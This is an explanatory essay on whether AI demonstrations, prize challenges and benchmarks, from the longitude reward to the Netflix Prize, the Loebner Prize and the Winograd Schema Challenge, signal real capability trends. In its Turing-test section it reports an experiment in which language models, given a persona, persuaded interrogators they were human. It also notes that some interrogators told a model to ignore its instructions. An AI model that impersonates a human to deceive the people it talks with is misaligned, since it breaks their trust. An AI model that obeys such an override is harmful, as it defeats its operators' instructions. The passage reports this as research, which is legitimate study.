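# Do public AI demonstrations and prize challenges signal real capability trends?

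## What are prize challenges, staged contests and demonstrations?

Prize challenges, staged contests and demonstrations are public events that show what a machine can do. They are much older than computers. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a large reward for a practical way to find a ship's longitude. In artificial intelligence (AI) they have included races for driverless cars, chess and Go matches against champions, mathematics olympiads and many company videos. These events are the part of the field that most people see, and forecasters often treat them as evidence of how fast machines are improving.

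It is less clear whether these events are good evidence of capability trends. A win shows that a machine could do a task once, on a chosen day and under agreed rules. It may not show that the same ability will soon appear in offices or on roads, and sometimes the ability existed before any public event demonstrated it.

### Who sets the task and who keeps the score

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for the first or best entrant to reach a stated technical goal. The longitude reward is the usual example. A staged contest is a match between a machine and people, or between machines, arranged for a public audience. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul, nineteen years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. In a demonstration, the maker of a system shows it to others and chooses the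 task, the conditions and what to publish. Examples include the first public showing of machine translation, in 1954, and edited product videos.

| | Inducement prize | Staged contest | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | The sponsor | The organisers, who usually adopt an existing game or exam | The maker |
| Who sets the conditions? | The sponsor, in published rules | The organisers and the two sides, by agreement | The maker |
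| Who scores? | The sponsor's judges | The rules of the game, or outside judges | The maker, or the audience by eye |
| Who can hide failures? | Teams that drop out before the trial | The maker, but only before the match | The maker, at every stage |

The kinds differ most in whether outsiders see the failures (last row). Everyone watching the match in Seoul saw Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo in the fourth game. If DeepMind had played the same five games in private, it could have published only its four wins.

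Real events do not always fit one category. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each reported a gold-medal score, 35 points out of 42, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts that the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI ran its test alone and had three former medallists grade its answers. Google's result was therefore close to a staged contest, while OpenAI's, on the same six problems, was a demonstration. Even the official grading covered only the answers, and the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that his organisation could not validate the methods, the computing power or the absence of human help.

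The mathematician Terence Tao explained at the time why that matters. Suppose a team leader gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions to make them easier to work with, lets all six students work together, or collects six answers and submits the best one. The students still write every solution, yet a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold. In Tao's last example, the students all fail and the leader quietly withdraws the team so that nobody learns it took part. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with almost every one of these aids, so the details matter for ranking systems against each other and much less for whether the ability exists. That seems right, though showing that an ability exists is a low bar.

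### Capability, reliability and deployment

Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes under favourable conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds in ordinary use. Deployment is routine use by people who depend on the result.

An AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) might be asked to change an airline booking by finding the reservation, checking the fare rules, moving the passenger to Thursday's flight and charging the correct difference. If it manages this once, it has the capability. If it succeeds nine times in ten, with each attempt independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 99.999%, but the chance of five successes is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The maker of a demonstration who can pick the best attempt needs only one success, whereas an airline needs the agent to succeed consistently.

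Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two test sets, one of airline customer-service requests much like the one above and one of general assistant work such as web research, and ran every task five times. A model that succeeds on a task in a fraction *p* of the runs has a consistency of (2*p* − 1)² on that task. This is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, 0 when it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 when it succeeds in four runs out of five. The team also reworded the instructions, deliberately made the agents' tools fail, and had each agent rate its own confidence.

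Over those two years, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the general ones. Many models still had trouble when the same request was reworded. On the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models broke the rules least. The airline set had only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, and each test set used a single software framework. The results are good evidence that capability and reliability can improve at different rates, but weaker evidence of how much those rates differ in general.

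Results can also change as an opponent learns a program's weaknesses, as happened with the Go program HandTalk. In Go, the weaker side may start with extra stones on the board. In 1995 HandTalk, with a 13-stone start, beat two of three trainee professionals who had each played it only once before. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a far weaker amateur, gave it 20 stones and won. computer-go.info attributes this mainly to the many games Gailly had played to study the program's weaknesses, though his commercial version may also have been weaker than the one used in 1995. Anyone who saw only the 1995 games would have badly overrated HandTalk as an everyday opponent.

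People sometimes deploy AI systems that are not yet reliable. Programmers adopted AI coding assistants that still made many mistakes, because a person checks the code before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone. Organisations can also misjudge a system, as New York City did when it deployed a chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Deployment therefore shows only that someone thought the results were worth the errors.

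### Benchmarks and the common task method

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A held-out test uses material that entrants cannot see before they are scored. Both are now common in AI research, which previously relied largely on demonstrations.

Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled a time when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for work without asking for deliverables, and laboratories showed their progress with "toy" demonstrations. John Pierce, a prominent research manager, had written of the field, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a pyramid in which each grant proposal promised more than the last, and researchers declared the previous round's problems solved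 so that they could move on, until the funding collapsed. When Church took up the basic problem of labelling words as nouns or verbs, colleagues told him that all of syntax had already been solved.

American funding for language technology returned in the mid-1980s under Charles Wayne, who put evaluation first. According to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), DARPA has organised most of its speech and language research this way since 1987, originally to guard against fraud. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, describes the procedure, which is known as the common task method. The organisers publish a detailed definition of the task and the scoring software, and give every entrant the same data for building and tuning systems. They keep back a separate test set for periodic public evaluations, which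 a neutral body (the National Bureau of Standards, later NIST) scores automatically. The entrants then meet and must reveal their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

Surviving notes from the early speech-recognition tests describe problems with both the systems and the testing. In the first round, two laboratories ran their systems on 100 recorded sentences each and also on live visitors. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, records that the visitors were supposed to read 30 sentences in half an hour, waiting for the machine to recognise each one, but the systems got through only three to five. They could recognise speech but were too slow for practical use. Pallett also warned that researchers who keep re-running experiments on the same test sentences are in effect training on them, a complaint that has persisted ever since.

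By the June 1988 round the Bureau had standard scoring software and 300 test sentences, and it held other material back for later years. Eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in data available for building systems, so researchers agreed on a training set that left them out. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) reports that in the earlier live tests the systems made more errors with the visitors than with some of the highly practised speakers whom certain laboratories used for their demonstrations, so the choice of speaker could make a system look more accurate.

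What a score from such a test measures can be stated exactly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the error of a system *f* on *n* test items as

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is an item, *y*ᵢ the right answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one. This average is a fair estimate of the error on new items if three conditions hold: the builders did not use the test items, the items are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and there are enough of them. Size matters more than one might guess. For a system that gets 90% of sentences right, the standard error on 100 sentences is 3 percentage points, and on 300 it is still 1.7.

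The estimate applies only to more items of the same kind. A held-out test stops an entrant from picking the easy cases, but it doesn't make the cases resemble real work. Church and Hestness report that their colleague Jack Godfrey saw a large gap between how systems did on standard academic tests and on the tasks that sponsors in government and industry actually had.

Researchers complained that being tested twice a year was like first grade. Liberman recalls that within a few years, the same people were testing themselves every hour. Error rates on these tasks typically fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off. This pattern gives observers a baseline for noticing surprises, which they cannot get from a single match or video.

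### Four questions for every case

The same four questions can be put to a desert race, a chess match or a product launch:

1. Did comparable capability reach ordinary use?
2. After what lag?
3. By the same route?
4. Did the event fit the trend that came before it?

The lag is the number of years between the public event and comparable capability in deployment. "Comparable" means the same sort of task at about the same level, without the special help available at the event. A useful spin-off does not count. For recent events, we can give only a lower bound. If a feat from 2024 has no counterpart in daily use at the end of 2026, the lag is at least two years.

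The route, meaning the technical approach, can change completely after an event. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested whether a program could work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it means the demonstrators. The designers wanted a test that programs could not pass using word statistics, so that success would require common sense. At a 2016 competition, no system got beyond the first round. Yet Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* reports that language models trained on large quantities of text soon reached about 90% on a standard set of these problems. Anyone who concluded from the 2016 failure that machines would first need hand-built common sense would have been wrong about the route and probably about the date.

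Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing the past rate of change. An event that matches such a forecast adds little information about the trend, however impressive it is. Whether the AI results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) were informative is disputed. Traders on prediction markets had thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result was a surprise relative to expectations. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the result was uninformative given what earlier systems could do and which problems came up, since the exam had one hard problem instead of the usual two. The first view compares the result with what people expected, and the second compares it with what previous systems had scored. The second comparison is the better guide to a technical trend, since people can be surprised simply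 because they weren't paying attention.

### The bias towards remembered successes

Asking these questions only about famous events is not enough, because the answers partly determine which events become famous. In a hypothetical set of 100 public events, suppose 20 led to something in ordinary use. If people remember 90% of those successes and 10% of the other events, they remember 18 successes and 8 failures, so the success rate among remembered events is about 69%, compared with a true rate of 20%. The same bias occurs whenever successes are easier to recall than failures.

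There are many signs that successful contests and demonstrations are remembered better than unsuccessful ones. The 2005 desert race for driverless cars is an established part of the technology's history. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle is known mostly to specialists, although the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* describes it as among the flagship projects of a 1980s computing programme. The Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million for landing a rover on the Moon and expired in 2018 with no winner. Surveys of contests can have the same bias. In *Academic Competitions*, Escalante and Kruchinina say they chose breakthrough competitions as their examples, then suggest that contests in other fields had similar results. Their examples can't support that, because their selection excluded contests that changed nothing.

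Some failures do become famous. Church and Rau (1995), in *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing*, wanted to avoid feeding the hype by mentioning only successes, so they recalled the machine-translation boom that began with the 1954 demonstration and ended with a sobering official report in 1966. But people remember that episode because it makes a good cautionary tale. They are most likely to forget the dull events, where a team showed something moderately impressive and little came of it.

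A fairer sample starts from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every prize a sponsor announced or every yearly round of a competition, including the rounds nobody won. Company demonstrations usually have no such list, because only the company knows how many attempts preceded the one it showed.

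## Do inducement prizes bring about the technology they pay for?

An inducement prize lets a sponsor buy a result without choosing who will produce it, and the sponsor pays only if someone succeeds. With a research grant, the funder pays for the work in advance and loses the money if the work fails. Economists call grants "push" funding and prizes "pull" funding.

Prizes and patents both exist because inventors capture only part of the value of their ideas. Competitors can copy a new method, so companies tend to spend less on research than would be best for society. Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, reviews the theory of when a prize is the right remedy. If a sponsor knows roughly what a technology would cost to develop and what it would be worth, a prize can be better than a patent because buyers don't have to pay a monopoly price for the finished product. If only the inventors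 know, patents probably work better, because a firm that expects to depend on sales has a reason to drop its weaker projects. The sponsor must also be able to describe the goal in advance, which rules out most basic research.

### Who pays and who takes the risk

In 1919 the New York hotelier Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. He paid only the winner, Charles Lindbergh, who made the flight in May 1927. Six other airmen died preparing for the crossing or attempting it.

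The Ansari X Prize copied this model for spaceflight. In 1996 the non-profit X Prize Foundation offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, counts 26 teams from seven countries. The aircraft company Scaled Composites won in October 2004 after spending about $30 million. An X Prize spokesman told Scientific American that all the teams together spent a little over $60 million, while Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, put the total above $100 million.

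On either estimate, the average team spent far more than it could expect to win. If all 26 teams had an equal chance, each could expect about $385,000, but even the lower total works out at $2.3 million per team. Some teams probably overestimated their chances. Kay, who interviewed entrants and organisers, found that teams also wanted experience, reputation and a place in a future market. He reports similar spending in the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, a NASA contest held from 2006 to 2009 for reusable rockets that could take off and land vertically. Masten Space Systems spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million. Kay also reports that some experts recommend a purse of only a quarter to a third of the expected cost.

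Promoters call this leverage, and it is a bargain for the sponsor, but the cost to society is everything the entrants spent, including the money that went into 25 losing projects. Paying for several attempts is worthwhile when nobody knows which design will work, but wasteful when the designs are much alike. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the US Congressional Budget Office, warned Congress in 2004 that a prize does not change a project's underlying risks and rewards. A sponsor with a risky and expensive goal would therefore have to offer a very large sum.

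A winner also has to do only what the rules require. The Ansari prize required two flights in a fortnight, which is far short of a passenger service. Blue Origin flew its first paying passenger to the edge of space in 2021, 17 years after the prize was won, in a capsule on top of a vertical rocket. Virgin Galactic, which licensed the winning team's technology, began commercial flights in 2023, 19 years after the win. Neither company has made such trips routine. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane in 1939, about twelve years after Lindbergh's flight, in large flying boats that stopped to refuel on the way.

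A sponsor can make payment depend on ordinary use of the technology. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator, but tied most of the payment to sales. Whirlpool met the technical specifications in 1993 and then had to sell at least 250,000 units by 1997. Williams reports that sales fell short, which many people blamed on the high price, and that the company never received the prize. If the test had been purely technical, the sponsors would have paid in full despite the low sales.

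### Would the technology have arrived anyway?

Winning a prize does not show that the prize caused the invention. Measuring its effect would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the prize, which nobody can observe. The comparison is especially hard because sponsors prefer goals that look reachable. Suppose a laboratory test costs $80,000 and its price is halving every year. A sponsor who offers a prize for getting the price down to $10,000 will have a winner in about three years, even if the offer doesn't change what anyone does.

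The Archon X Prize for Genomics offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes in ten days at less than $10,000 each. While the prize was still open, Williams pointed out that several firms had been investing in faster sequencing before it was announced. The sponsors may have chosen the goal for the same reasons the firms were investing in it. In 2013 the X Prize Foundation cancelled the contest because sequencing companies were already closing in on its goals on their own.

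Orteig's prize has a similar history. His first offer ran for five years and drew no serious attempt. He renewed it for the same amount, and within a few years several teams were ready to fly. Aircraft engines had become much more reliable in the meantime.

A prize can still matter in such cases if it brings the date forward or improves the result. Getting a vaccine to poor countries a few years earlier saves lives even if it would have arrived eventually. But a count of successful prizes can't show whether the prizes made such a difference. Williams notes that sponsors had paid out all but a handful of about 200 prizes on a list compiled by the consultancy McKinsey. That may be because prizes work well, but sponsors may also choose easy goals, and such lists may miss many failures.

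### Medals for farm machines

Brunt and colleagues found a way round much of this problem in the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Between 1839 and 1939 the society announced its prizes for farm machinery a year ahead and tested the entries in practical trials. At one trial its engineers used a purpose-built instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough. Inventors submitted 15,032 entries and won 1,986 awards. The three economists searched more than 900,000 British patents for those covering the same kinds of machine, and looked for a rise in the categories where the society had announced prizes. Their model has the form

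expected patents = exp(*a* × log(prize money) + *b* × medals + category + year + trend),

where *b* is roughly the proportional rise in patents for each extra medal. The last three terms allow for differences between kinds of machine, for good and bad years, and for each category's own trend.

The society usually chose which categories to reward, and it might have chosen those in which inventors were already busy. But between 1856 and 1872 it followed a fixed three-year rotation: machines for tillage and drainage, then for growing and harvesting crops, then for preparing crops for market and feeding cattle. Invention is unlikely to have followed the same cycle without the prizes, so any rise in invention that matched the rotation was probably caused by them.

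Over the century, Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents. In the rotation years, an extra gold medal was associated with 12 to 16% more patents in its category, and with 23% more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew. Doubling the prize money added less than 1%. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of one machine, so the medals were probably valuable as advertising. Inventors who never entered the competitions also patented more in the rewarded categories, and the economists found no sign that inventors had just switched from other kinds of machine.

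These estimates are imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1% to 25% for the lower gold-medal figure, and the effect on renewed patents is no longer statistically significant once the model also includes prize money. Some inventors may have held back a patent until their category's turn came, which would produce the same pattern without any extra invention. The weak results for the other years are also hard to explain, because the prizes should have looked more effective in those years if the society had been favouring busy fields. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation helped by giving inventors longer to prepare.

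At least one of the society's gold medals was offered for something that had already been invented. In 1876 its representative at an exhibition in Philadelphia saw an American harvester that tied the cut corn into bundles. The society then offered a gold medal for such a machine. Its judges rejected every entry in 1877, and the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won the next year with an improved version. The offer may have hastened the improvement.

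Moser and Nicholas (*Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, 2013) studied the 1851 exhibition at the Crystal Palace in London, where juries gave awards to finished products. After 1851, American patenting rose by 40% for the prize-winning technologies compared with the other exhibits. The difference remained after they allowed for earlier trends in each technology. They also compared the winners with technologies featured on the front page of a popular science magazine, and concluded that publicity may explain much of the effect. The exhibitors had no stated target, so these awards were not inducement prizes. But the result is evidence that a well-publicised success draws others into a field, which a prize can do even if its original offer had no effect.

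The only randomized evidence here is a small experiment that Williams describes. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani gave more than 500 skilled programmers a ten-day problem from NASA. Some groups competed for $1,000 and others for a prize without cash, and the money nearly doubled their performance. This shows that cash can increase effort on a short task, but it is weak evidence about whether a prize can bring about a new kind of machine.

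### Zorina Khan's case against prizes

Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, looks at a much wider set of historical prizes and judges them far less favourably. One of her complaints is that advocates leave out the failures. A French society for encouraging industry had offered 184,000 francs in prizes by 1820 but paid out only 41.6% of it, and some of its prizes attracted no entries. The longitude reward also has a mixed record. Spain, Venice and Holland had offered large sums for the same thing without success, nobody ever officially won the British reward, and its board spent about as much on salaries and other expenses as on awards.

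Khan also found that judges often based awards more on who the inventor was than on the merit of the invention. Among prominent British inventors, an elite education doubled the chance of receiving a prize, while training in science or technology made no significant difference. In a sample of about 20,000 entries at American industrial fairs, richer exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals. Inventors also had reason to avoid prizes, since the Royal Society of Arts in London at first refused to reward patented inventions. In *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of the society's prizes, Khan found that people with commercially valuable inventions typically patented them and ignored the prizes.

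Khan disagrees with Brunt and colleagues partly because her evidence comes from different kinds of prize. Her strongest evidence concerns committees that judged merit by their own standards, and prizes that required inventors to give up patents. The agricultural society tested machines with instruments and accepted patented ones, and most modern inducement prizes also let winners keep their rights. A jury also has little to judge when the prize is for a flight to Paris. However, Khan's point about missing failures applies to every kind of prize.

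Most studies of modern prizes follow a single contest with nothing to compare it with, so they do little to settle the question. Kay covers the Ansari prize, the Lunar Lander Challenge and DARPA's vehicle races, all already considered successes. He shows convincingly that prizes attracted students, volunteers and small firms that seldom win government contracts, but he can't show what those people would have built without the prizes.

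Fiona Murray and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, used observation, interviews and surveys to study the $10 million Progressive Automotive X Prize, a contest for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They found that writing the specifications and running the competition were much harder than economic theory assumes, and that cash and patents motivated the teams differently than it predicts. The study does not estimate how much innovation the prize caused. Three teams won in 2010, as Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot record, but none of their cars went into mass production. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, reviewed the field and found little quantitative evidence either way.

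### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a better way of predicting how its customers would rate films. Culliton, Tu and colleagues, in *Industry competitions*, describe the data. Entrants received 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films, and had to predict about 2.8 million more that Netflix kept back. Netflix scored the predictions by their root-mean-square error,

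RMSE = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²],

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted number of stars and *r*ᵢ the number the customer actually gave. The company's own program, Cinematch, had an error of 0.9525 on the final test. The winner had to cut this by 10%, to 0.8572. On a scale of one to five stars, that meant reducing the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

One team beat Cinematch within six days. After a year the best entry was 8.4% better than Cinematch, but the remaining 1.6 points took almost two more years. More than 40,000 teams from 186 countries took part, and towards the end leading teams began to merge. One merged team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won in 2009 with an error of 0.8567. A rival alliance had the same score but lost because it submitted 20 minutes later.

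The winning entry blended the predictions of more than 100 separate models. Blending helps because models make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but the benefit of adding more models soon shrinks. Suppose *M* models have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The mean squared error of their average is then *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*M* times that of a single model. If *ρ* is 0.9, averaging ten models reduces the RMSE by 4.6%, and averaging a hundred reduces it by 5.1%. The extra half a percentage point is well worth ninety more models to a team just short of the threshold for a $1 million prize, but not to a company that has to maintain them all.

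Netflix never put the full ensemble into service. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, two of its engineers, wrote in a 2012 post on the company's blog that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then Netflix had also moved towards streaming, where it could see what people watched and depended less on their star ratings. Khan also cites the changed market as a reason the company gained little from the winning code.

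Netflix used two methods from an entry that had won a smaller, interim prize in 2007. One was matrix factorisation, which represents each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. The other was a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Netflix's engineers first had to adapt both to handle more than 5 billion ratings, compared with 100 million in the contest, and to process new ratings as they came in. The contest therefore brought useful methods to customers soon after it began, although the entry that won the $1 million did not reach them.

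The 10% target was a poor guide to commercial value. According to Culliton and colleagues, a 1% reduction in customer cancellations was reported at the time to be worth $10 million a year. The contest measured only errors in predicted star ratings, and reducing those errors would not necessarily persuade anyone to keep a subscription.

### The Google Lunar X Prize

In 2007 the X Prize Foundation and Google offered $30 million in prizes, including $20 million for the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. The organisers extended the deadline several times, from 2012 to March 2018. None of the five teams remaining in the final year launched, so nobody won the main prize. The foundation blamed difficulties with fundraising, technology and regulation. It had paid out $5.25 million in interim prizes, mostly for hardware that teams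 had tested on Earth.

Lack of money was a large part of the problem. The lander built by SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, cost about $100 million, five times the first prize. Scaled Composites had spent three times its prize money, but it had backing from the billionaire Paul Allen and a plausible market in space tourism. Teams receive prize money only at the end, so they need other backers long before then. Few investors could see who would pay for private Moon landings after the prize ended.

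SpaceIL carried on without the prize, and its lander crashed on the Moon in 2019. In February 2024 the American company Intuitive Machines made the first private soft landing, although its craft tipped over, and Firefly Aerospace landed upright in March 2025. Neither had competed for the Google prize. NASA had hired both to deliver scientific instruments, under contracts worth more than $100 million each that paid them as the work progressed. The prize's failure in 2018 did not mean that private companies were far from being able to land on the Moon, since one did so within six years.

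## Which AI competitions picked out the methods that later succeeded?

Scientists and companies soon used the methods that won the ImageNet contest in recognising photographs and the CASP contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. The techniques that won two language contests, the Loebner Prize and the Winograd Schema Challenge, played no part in what worked later. Competitions can also mislead people about timing, as the Lunar X Prize did about when private companies would land on the Moon.

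### The Loebner Prize

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 the average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for a yearly contest based on this test. Stuart Shieber was a referee at the first round, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, and describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers knew that no program could pass the full test, so they limited each conversation to one topic, chose judges with no special knowledge of computers, and told them not to use "trickery or guile". Six programs and two people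 took part. Equipment failures had removed two more people and cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to seven. Ten judges ranked the participants from least to most human, then marked the point where they thought the programs ended and the people began.

Joseph Weintraub won $1,500 with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a person. It looked for keywords and repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns swapped, as the chatbot ELIZA had done in the 1960s. When a judge ended a question with "aren't you?", the program ended its reply with "aren't i?" Whimsical conversation is more a style than a topic, and in that style a senseless reply can pass for a joke. When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, he suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, but the rules forbade this. Three judges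 decided that Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a computer, one of them because she seemed to know too much about the subject to be a person.

Shieber admired Weintraub's ingenuity but thought the contest was a mistake. He argued that a technology prize needs a clear purpose and a goal just beyond current technology. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight met both conditions. Its sponsor announced it in 1959, when the basic science already existed, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber then imagined a flight prize set up in 1492 and awarded every year for the highest flight. The first winner has springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing before the next contest, so everyone builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the organisers conclude that flight has made little progress. Robert Epstein, who ran the 1991 contest, had said that it showed little progress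 since ELIZA. Shieber replied that researchers had learned a great deal in that time, but nothing that would yet improve a chatbot's ranking.

He extended the objection to any test easy enough for the machines of the day. His example was a series of language-understanding tests that DARPA ran by the common task method. Entrants in those tests were replacing linguistic analysis with keyword-spotting.

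Loebner replied, in a piece reposted as *why a loebner prize*, that a guaranteed yearly award gave people time for long-term work. He argued that entrants had to beat only one another, and that weak early winners would encourage others to try. He added that research on springs might have had other uses, such as in the suspension of mail coaches. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who chaired the prize committee, expected that for a long time the contest would teach people more about social psychology than about AI.

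The later rounds support Shieber. The organisers lifted the limits on topic and questioning in 1995, which removed the loophole Weintraub had used, but better methods did not follow. The contest lasted until 2019, when a chatbot called Mitsuku won for the fifth time. Mitsuku still relied on handwritten rules that matched patterns in what people typed.

### Language models and the Turing test

The programs that eventually passed the Turing test were large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment, first released in 2025, with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, and then chose which one was human. Some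 models received only background facts about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. After 1,023 games, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 that lasted 15 minutes each.

| System | Given the persona? | Length of game | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
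|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

A rate of 50% means that interrogators could not tell the model from a person. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50%, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

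The slangy persona may resemble Weintraub's tricks, and Jones and Bergen accept that style mattered. But the model had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game, and they think superficial tricks alone could not achieve that. They conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. The few who typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions were right most often, but the 1991 rules would have forbidden both tactics.

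Segersven and Henttonen (2026) later found the same result in Finnish, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona, and expected Finnish judges to recognise it because Finnish is scarce in training data and people write it very differently in formal and casual settings. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges often took casual Finnish as a sign of a person, but they were right in only two of the 23 exchanges where they gave that reason. The sample is small, and "passing" meant only that the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Judges who are right about two-thirds of the time could also have produced this result, so Jones and Bergen's larger experiment is better evidence.

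By 2025, hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots built on language models, before one had formally passed a Turing test. Anyone relying on such a test to learn that machines could hold a conversation would have found out more than two years late.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test that would be harder to pass with tricks. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, including several of the challenge's organisers, recounts its history. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, gets one version right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on average.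 People choose correctly because they know how objects fit into containers, and the designers assumed that a program would need this knowledge too.

Six systems entered the only Winograd schema competition, held in 2016, and none got past the first round. That round consisted of 60 pronoun questions that lacked the matched pairs of a true Winograd schema. The best system scored 58% using a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Most of the other entrants had written the facts needed for the published examples into their programs, which did no better than chance on new questions.

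Researchers kept using Levesque's questions as a benchmark, and scores rose quickly. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018. Kocijan and colleagues report scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, on nearly the same set of questions.

The new systems were language models. One way to use such a model is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and compare the probabilities of the two sentences:

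P("… because the trophy is too large") against P("… because the suitcase is too large").

A model that has learned from enough text usually gives the first a higher probability. Researchers then improved the scores by training models further on similar questions. The 90.1% system was trained on about 44,000 such questions, written by paid online workers.

Kocijan and colleagues deny that this amounted to common sense. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 test sentences could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree falls on a roof and the speaker must get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. When another team corrected for such clues, lenient scoring and the extra training, the models' scores dropped significantly. A model might also be able to use the fact about trophies and suitcases to interpret a pronoun, but not to plan how to pack a box.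 The designers concede that they were wrong to assume machines must solve the problem as people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that clever engineers would beat the challenge without solving the problem of understanding.

The 90% benchmark score in 2019 did not prove common sense, but dismissing the method for that reason would have been a serious mistake. The same general approach led to the chatbots that reached the public three years later. The 2019 results were an early sign of this success, which the 2016 contest had barely hinted at.

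### ImageNet

From 2010 to 2017, entrants in the ImageNet challenge wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers supplied more than a million labelled photographs for training and withheld the labels of the test photographs. A program could guess five labels for each photograph and made an error if none was the official one.

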